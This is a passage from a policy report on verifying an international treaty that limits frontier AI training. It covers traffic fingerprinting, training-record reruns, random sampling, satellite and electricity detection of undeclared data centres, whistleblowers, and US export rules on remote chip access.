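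Suppose a group sends out 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at 200 bytes each including packaging, for a total of 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take 28 hours. An ordinary training run exchanges updates many thousands of times.

Scher and Thiergart think the limits would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. But developers are learning to train with less communication, so a limit that works today could fail within a few years. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though these models are small by frontier standards.

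Inspectors could also record the traffic without reading it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep the hashes, and can later pick any one and require the operator, who keeps the data, to submit the matching portion for a confidential check. An optical splitter lets the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive, so it knows they get only hashes.

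An operator might still hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of its addressing information. The device would even out the timing and replace the unused parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Reducing such leaks is useful even if some remain, because copying out a 2-terabyte model at one megabit a second would take about six months.

The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of a forbidden training run out, but it would not stop the run itself. Someone would also have to check the building for hidden cables and radios. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

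### Records, reruns and random checks

An operator can also keep evidence of how it trained a model. During training, it periodically saves the weights, logs the data used between saves, and gives inspectors hashes of both. An inspector can then choose two consecutive saves, repeat the logged steps from the earlier one, and check whether the result matches the later one.

If the rerun matches the log, that is good evidence that the operator trained the model as logged, but it can't rule out another run that the operator never logged. An operator might also write code or choose data to pass a partial rerun. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for this kind of cheating, and Ansari places these training records at the research stage. The rerun is essential because without it the log is only self-reporting, which cannot replace external verification, according to the United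 Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

Inspectors can check computing done for customers in a similar way, by repeating some of the requests and comparing the answers. Chips don't always give exactly the same result, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. The allowance has to be narrow because an operator could hide information in those differences.

Nobody can afford to rerun everything, but a random sample can be surprisingly powerful. If a share f of the chips did forbidden work and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is

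1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips did forbidden work, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The same formula works for records, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting in 0.1 per cent of them with 96 per cent probability. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many records there are, so a huge data centre doesn't need many more checks than a large one.

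Very few random checks are enough to catch a big violation. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use 79 per cent of A's computing for the year, so two checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of hitting it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 8 per cent, and 37 checks would give a 95 per cent chance.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The inspectors choose at random, and the operator can't predict or influence the choice.
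- The operator commits to its records, for example by handing over hashes, before it learns which ones the inspectors will check.
- The list from which they choose is complete.
- f counts time as well as chips. If a tenth of the chips do forbidden work for a tenth of the time, a check of one chip at one moment has only a 1 per cent chance of hitting it.
- Each check recognises forbidden work whenever it hits some.

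The last assumption is probably the least realistic. If checks that land on forbidden work recognise it only half the time, the chance that 300 checks will detect any falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If checks on an honest operator wrongly find a violation once in a thousand times, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. The treaty would need a procedure for re-examining such findings before anyone made an accusation public.

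To see whether the list is complete, inspectors also need the total from the accounting formula.

### A data centre that both sides trust

A will not want to send its code and weights to a rival's computers for the reruns. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, whose hardware and software both sides have examined. A brings in its secret data, the computers run a test that both sides have agreed on, and only the result leaves the data centre. The result might be that a record matches its hash, or that a model scored 12 per cent on a test for dangerous knowledge.

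Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a well-established principle by which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result but can be certain that it is genuine. Some recent Nvidia chips offer a version called confidential computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that this works today on a limited scale for tasks that aren't very sensitive.

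A rival government would be a much tougher opponent than a cloud company's customers. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of Intel's SGX, an older system of this kind. According to Ansari, the versions on AI chips also could not yet protect a job spread over several chips, while frontier training uses thousands. A jointly trusted data centre would therefore need strong physical security as well as protections built into the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes running the checks on computers disconnected from every network. It lists zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it, as a possible alternative once they mature. For now, they take too much computing to cover a large training run.

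The building can stay fairly small, because it handles only samples. Scher and Thiergart still call it "a tall order". The two governments would have to agree on where to put the building, who supplies its chips and who guards it. They would also need hashes from the working data centres to know that A had brought in the right data. Even a correctly run test might measure danger poorly, as audits of model behaviour have shown.

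### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible sources of evidence into six layers. They think each layer could eventually be enough to verify compliance on its own if states developed it fully.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip did | Suppliers that one side doesn't trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
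| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that the declared work adds up to the expected total | Unsolved technical problems; needs a trusted place for reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff about any kind of violation | Loyal or frightened staff may keep quiet |
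| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

Features on the chips could give the most precise evidence. One design that Ansari describes would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip to count down an allowance of computing. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and the owner's software can access them.

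American companies design most advanced AI chips, so China would also have to trust that a chip that reports on its owner does nothing else. Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem because both sides can inspect them before installation. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, housed in a tamper-detecting case, that monitors an existing chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

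The layers that rely on people need much less preparation. A covert training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. But a government that punishes informers and their families can keep a secret for a long time, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

Several weak layers of verification can together catch most violations if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss fewer than 2 per cent. Real layers would not be that independent, because one security service could threaten the staff, coach them for interviews and tamper with the sensors. Baker and colleagues claim only that the layers are "largely" independent.

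### How soon the methods could work

Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research before anyone can use them. They were more hopeful about physical access, which can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues similarly concluded that states could start with whistleblowers and interviews, but that a state determined to cheat could probably evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

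Harack and colleagues sound more optimistic. They consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, even if training across scattered sites becomes easy and algorithms improve quickly. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI in weapons even then. Their optimism depends on governments paying for the work, so it doesn't really contradict the other two studies. The three studies are also not fully independent, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage both co-wrote Harack's study and Brundage co-wrote Baker's.

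Costs are harder to compare than dates. The location servers and the demonstration device for network traffic would be cheap. Fitting verification equipment throughout real data centres would be a major investment, and a jointly trusted data centre would add to the cost.

Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a survey on 24 November 2026. They group verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treat the three as complementary. Inspectors and interviews seem to belong to oversight, reruns and cryptographic records to proof, and monitored chips and networks to infrastructure. They also want research on verification that both China and the United States can trust. This seems sensible, since Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on a device that only American engineers had built and tested, and vice versa.

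Some teams began building equipment in 2026. Amodo, a hardware company that develops such equipment, hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it says that it is building a pilot system to recompute declared work, with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. According to the same article, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team decides what to test and publishes both failures and successes. That is a good arrangement, but the article gives no results from either project. Of the three efforts, only Kimpson's has published measurements, and they are from one chip.

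### Rules on research

Better algorithms weaken any limit on training runs, so some people who want to halt the development of superintelligence would also restrict research into AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a rule, without deciding which research it should forbid. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which developed a draft treaty with such restrictions.

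Counting computing is of little help here. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with the capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips, or a total of around 10²¹ FLOP. A's 100,000 chips could do that much computing in 25 seconds. Inspectors would need to make almost four million random checks on a year's work at that site to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a computation that small. A researcher could also use eight chips in an office, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

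Research becomes easier to notice as it gets closer to practical use, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need bigger tests to find the good ones. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors check the training code run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still invent a better algorithm, but would have trouble using it on any large declared cluster without someone asking where it came from.

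To check the research itself, inspectors would have to focus more on people and documents. Scher lists 28 measures, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, search warrants, undercover operations and automated reviews of companies' code. Several have precedents. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to matter for frontier AI, so inspectors would have a limited number of people to monitor.

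Scher also guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. A large fall is plausible because companies and investors usually avoid openly illegal work. The estimate applies less to a government that runs a secret project, since it can exempt its own scientists from the law.

These measures could do a lot of harm. A government could use a ban on dangerous research to spy on its critics or stop work it dislikes, and inspectors who read unpublished research could leak it to competitors. Lie detectors, another of the measures, are too unreliable to decide anyone's guilt. A compute ceiling does not affect most scientists, but a research ban might require officials to judge whether an idea is too useful.

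Most of the measures also assume that people do the research. If AI systems take it over, a secret project may need only chips and a capable model, with very few employees who could inform on it. Inspectors could scan what AI systems do on declared chips for signs of forbidden research, and this raises fewer objections than reading a scientist's messages. But they could scan only the chips they knew about, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

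## Finding AI facilities that a state has not declared

Checks at declared data centres can't reveal any that country A has left off its declaration, and country B declares none. To find undeclared sites, outsiders have to start with evidence they can gather without the state's consent.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI chips into three problems in *How to Catch a GPU*: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding chips that are already outside monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous training comes to require fewer chips.

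### Following the chips

Few companies can supply the chips for a large AI data centre. The supply depends on TSMC and on the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need, although China is now starting to produce its own.

Outsiders can estimate the most chips a country could make, without visiting its factories, from its supply of a scarce part. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, used memory supply to do this for the Chinese company Huawei. It estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it could produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

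Sales records show who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an Nvidia H100 counts as two. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had identified the owners of 15.7 million and the sites of only 15 per cent. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to buyers in China that Epoch does not list separately, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere.

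Epoch AI has since located many more sites. Its database covered 13 American sites when it opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later, it listed 96 sites around the world. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The number of sites grew because Epoch looked in more places, not because of a treaty or new disclosure law.

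### Why an unlocated chip proves little

Most of the chips that Epoch hasn't located are ones it hasn't looked for or can't yet assign to a building. It focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and says it may miss many sites with less than 100 MW of power.

Some chips have been sold but are not in a data centre yet. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimated that only about 16 million were running, assuming a delay of three months between sale and use. The other 4 million or so had yet to be shipped, assembled or installed.

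Other missing chips are the result of accounting errors. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch discovered in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its figure for "other" owners, which had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search, so Epoch's error was about as large as the remainder they were worried about.

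Most of the unlocated chips may well be in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 per cent in China. Even if all of the 46 per cent that Epoch has located were in the United States, about 26 per cent of the world's total would be there at addresses Epoch doesn't know, which is more than China's entire share. The central estimates are rough, but if unlocated chips were a sign of secret projects, they would point to the United States before any other country.

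A secret project can also use known chips. When an AI company rents computing from a cloud company, Epoch counts the chips as the cloud company's, and the contracts are often confidential. A government could similarly use part of a building secretly, even if the building's address, owner and size are public.

Sales records become less useful when chips pass through middlemen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It could also have other causes, because countries don't always use the same method to record goods that travel through a third country. Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, the figures don't show which building the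 servers are in.

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips (C4ADS 2026). It counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned and thinks the true number is almost certainly higher.

### What satellites show

Epoch distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features. The cooling equipment usually extends outside the building because the chips produce so much heat, rows of backup generators stand alongside, and a substation connects the site to the grid.

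The search often begins with a tip. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned pictures of the area, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching a whole country without a tip would cost far more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives commercial prices from about $15 per square kilometre. At that price, covering 9.5 million square kilometres once, roughly the area of China or the United States, would cost over $140 million. Free pictures have less detail but still show land clearing and new roofs, so analysts can use them to decide where to buy detailed ones.

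Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The figure in a permit was almost identical. Epoch thinks its power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value if it identifies the equipment correctly. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

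The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. Epoch judged that particular buildings had started operating because the colours on their fans were blurred, which suggested that the fans were turning. At one building, it also relied on the cars parked outside. Its estimate for August 2026 is 170 MW of power for computing and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis.

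Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024, however, that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds and of what type. The Federation of American Scientists accepts the point about chips but still finds the pictures valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Both positions are reasonable. Epoch's figure of 81,000 depends on assumptions about which Huawei chips are inside, and the building might look much the same if Huawei had left half the racks empty.

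### The 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. The main reason is that large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3 per cent of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual.

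The last column of the table again assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 per cent use.

| H100-class chips | Power | What a satellite picture shows | Computing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site with extensive cooling | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
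| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The evidence for the exact limit is thin. It comes from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies sites from satellite pictures. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the only four smaller ones, which had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper pictures and more analysts.

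Epoch's figure of 100 MW doesn't contradict this, because Clymer's program shows whether software can recognise a data centre in a picture of the right place, while Epoch also has to find that place.

The amount of computing power that fits under 10 MW depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch estimates that Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200. A 10 MW building could therefore hold the equivalent of about 4,800 H100s with Horinger's hardware, or 11,800 with Colossus 2's. As chips improve, a building of the same size and power can do more training.

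The 10 MW limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a facility. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A secret site could be underwater, but Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered this less likely than a disguised or underground site on land. Training spread over many sites would be harder to find than training at one, because each site could be smaller.

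### Electricity, permits and suppliers

Unlike most shops and offices, an AI data centre tends to draw nearly the same amount of electricity day and night. A utility can pick out a steady load of 10 MW in its records, but aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW.

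The number of candidates grows quickly as the sites get smaller. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. This is probably an undercount, because their sources missed many in China. They put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. At that size, a data centre's electricity bill looks like that of many ordinary businesses. Foreign analysts would need the utility's help to see the bills, and country B has no reason to allow that.

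Building a data centre creates written records. In the United States, developers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Contractors advertise their projects, and grid operators announce large new customers. Epoch had six sources on total power for the OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas. They gave between 139 and 190 MW for each building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

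Official documents can be wrong or out of date. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements about one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis with satellite pictures, and found inconsistencies.

Countries also differ in how much they publish. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, partly because information about Chinese computing is generally hard to get. China still publishes some useful evidence, however. In September 2026 a local government announced that a second building in the western part of Horinger had passed a completion check, and Epoch used this to predict when the building would open. A foreign analyst probably has a more complete list of American data centres than of Chinese ones, mostly because of local permit rules and company publicity. Analysts can rarely tell from these documents which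 models are being trained.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Human sources can reveal things that satellite pictures can't, such as the purpose of a training run. Baker and colleagues list six layers of evidence, including whistleblowers and national intelligence, and treat satellite pictures only as a supplement to them. Human sources have a good record of exposing secret nuclear sites, including Syria's reactor.

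A small project has fewer people who might reveal it. Suppose each employee has a 1 per cent chance of informing another country, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent with 200 employees and about 18 per cent with 20. Real employees don't decide independently, because they share loyalties and a fear of punishment.

A treaty could require its members to protect employees who report violations to inspectors, but an engineer in a state outside the treaty who gives the same information to a foreign embassy may be guilty of espionage.

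Technical intelligence also has limits. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the data centre, and the data that goes in and out is modest and irregular. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals must be near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these sensors useful for confirming a suspicion, possibly even about an underground site, but not for searching a country.

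### What a missed site could train

Suppose that satellites miss a site just below the limit, with 10,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 per cent use, the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, after

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

Frontier models take much more compute to train. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same site four years. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in the imaginary treaty, would take nearly eight. Because frontier runs keep growing, a hidden site of fixed size would fall further behind each year.

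Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP than one of 10²⁵. A site with 1,000 chips, well below the 10 MW limit, could reach 10²⁵ in about 290 days. But a hidden site with 100,000 chips, the largest that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out, could reach 10²⁷ in the same time.

Better algorithms will make undeclared facilities harder to find. If they halved the computing needed for a dangerous capability every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 6,250 in four years, which is below the limit for satellite detection. That capability could still do harm, even though frontier developers would have moved on to much larger runs by then.

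Some proposed agreements would already require a search for much smaller sites. The strictest of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. Such a group needs about 16 kW and is too small for satellites to find, so an agreement that strict would have to rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and on people reporting what they know.

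Tracking new AI chips would gradually reduce the problem. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips sold before tracking began. Epoch found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, the older chips would provide about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 16 per cent after two. But there would be almost as many of them as before, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them. Tracking also requires the cooperation of the countries that make the chips, and a country that makes its own could keep them out of the system.

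### Combining evidence and checking false alarms

Sources can reinforce each other in this search, as they can at declared sites. Suppose, purely for illustration, that satellite pictures have a 50 per cent chance of revealing a hidden site, electricity records 40 per cent and informants 30 per cent. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one of them reveals the site is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79, or 79 per cent.

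In the worst case, electricity records and informants would reveal only sites that satellites had already found, and the combined chance of detection would still be 50 per cent. Real sources probably overlap only partly. Satellite images and electricity records complement each other well, because a data centre that looks like an ordinary building may still use far more power than an ordinary building would.

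False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from these figures, because hidden sites are rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that a country has 1,000 buildings that might be AI data centres and that five of them are. A search detects 80 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI sites | 4 | 1 | 5 |
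| Other buildings | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |

Of the 54 or so flagged buildings, four are AI data centres, or about 7 per cent. A minister who hears that the search is "80 per cent accurate" might easily conclude, wrongly, that a flagged building is probably an AI data centre.

Adding sources can make this worse. If three sources each wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary buildings, and analysts investigate every building that any of the three flags, they will investigate about 14 per cent of ordinary buildings. With the 79 per cent detection rate from the first example, fewer than 3 per cent of the flagged buildings would be AI facilities.

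Analysts can instead use one source to search and another to check the results. If they apply a second, independent test with the same error rates to the 54 flagged buildings, about three real sites and two or three ordinary buildings remain, so about 56 per cent of the buildings still flagged are real sites. However, the two tests together find only 64 per cent of hidden sites, compared with 80 per cent for the first test alone.

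A challenge inspection can establish whether a flagged building in country A is an AI data centre. If the building is in country B and B refuses a visit, other governments have to decide how to respond knowing only that it is slightly more likely than not to be one.

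## What other states can do about one that stays out, cheats or leaves

When a country refuses to allow a visit to a suspicious building, other governments can stop selling it chips, end joint research or withdraw their ambassadors. Lawyers call such steps retorsion. They are unfriendly but lawful, as long as no trade agreement or other treaty forbids them, and a government can take them against any state.

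Country A joined the imaginary treaty, so the other parties can do more if it cheats than they can about Country B, which never joined. A party injured by A's breach can take countermeasures, which means it can suspend a duty it owes A, such as a promise of low tariffs, until A complies. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the injured state must first call on A to comply, and its countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force. No state can lawfully use countermeasures to make B obey the treaty.

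### Making membership worth more than staying out

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to technology in exchange for restraint. Under Article IV, parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to help each other develop it. Article III forbids them to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, unless IAEA safeguards cover whatever they supply.

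A state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could once buy a reactor under safeguards while running a separate weapons programme. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell only to states that put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 2008 it made an exception for India, which was too important a partner and customer to exclude permanently. Exporters of AI chips would be tempted to make the same kind of exception for any large state that stayed outside an AI agreement.

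The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, put more pressure on non-parties. Article 4 required parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties, then to stop exporting the chemicals to them, and later to refuse their products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore shrank the market open to non-parties. From 1990 a fund also paid poorer countries' costs of complying. Every UN member has now joined. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

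Article 4 also makes an exception that allows parties to trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the protocol's controls and it has submitted the data to prove it. An AI treaty with the same clause would let country B buy chips without joining if it accepted the same limits and inspections as a member. That might suit a government that mainly objects to signing.

AI proposals borrow from both treaties. Belfield would deny advanced chips to states without a certified regulatory system. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes that an international body certify countries and that certified countries refuse goods made with the help of AI from uncertified ones. Customs officers would struggle to enforce this because, although they can find a banned chemical in a refrigerator, they can't tell whether an engineer designed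 a pump with a model trained in an uncertified country. The Montreal Protocol's parties considered a similar ban on goods made with the banned chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible.

The ozone treaty was also politically easier because the United States, the largest producer of the chemicals, supported it, and industry was developing substitutes. In AI, the leading producers are the likely holdouts, and a government that wants the most capable model has no substitute for it.

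### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States already uses chips as leverage, though not to obtain inspections. By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against such rentals, and it took effect three days later. The rule is meant to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology", according to its text as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

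The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the site gives, or will give, a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The restricted countries are Macau and the states under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

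The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that capacity, 750 chips would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is just below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and about 1 per cent of the imaginary treaty's ceiling.

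A data centre that already has its chips can also need a licence if it starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already renting above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

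The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. When BIS reviews an application, it will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These five governments can therefore improve their access to chips by doing more to prevent diversion.

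Chinese companies have no comparable way to earn access, because the restriction depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese developer that opened its laboratory to inspectors would still need its suppliers to get licences. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says BIS will review applications case by case. BIS could therefore in principle reward developers for accepting inspections, but none of the published summaries mentions such a policy.

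China's foreign ministry called the US restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

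The objection about jurisdiction has some merit. A country may refuse to sell its own goods, but here the United States also regulates what foreign companies do with chips they already own. European governments protested in 1982, when Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. But China has used the same method. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and suspended them a month later.

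### Data centres that American companies run abroad

A government can also try to influence a foreign data centre through the company that runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 per cent of the total investment value. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 per cent of the value.

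International law recognises a state's claim to regulate what its companies do abroad. The United States could therefore order American companies that operate data centres abroad to keep records of large training runs, check what customers say they are using the computing power for, or cut off a developer that refuses inspectors. Such orders would apply to chips already in use, while traditional export controls apply mainly at the point of sale.

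Richardson and colleagues treat investment as a rough measure of computing power. They combine their figure with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76.

The American government might have a legal claim over about 76 per cent of the world's capacity. The figure is uncertain because the data end in 2024, 36 per cent of the foreign investment has no identified operator, and many Chinese projects are probably missing.

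The United States can claim legal authority over American companies that operate data centres abroad, but the host country has its own claim and can forbid them to obey Washington. China can make the same kind of claim over its companies abroad. American leverage is strongest in Europe, the Americas and parts of the Middle East, where American operators are common. It has little effect on a government that runs its own data centres with its own companies.

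Other countries have some leverage over the United States as well. American developers want to sell in Europe, and their chips depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and memory made mostly in South Korea. But these suppliers earn a lot from American customers, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so a threat to cut off supplies unless the United States allowed inspections in Texas would not be very believable.

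### When a party cheats

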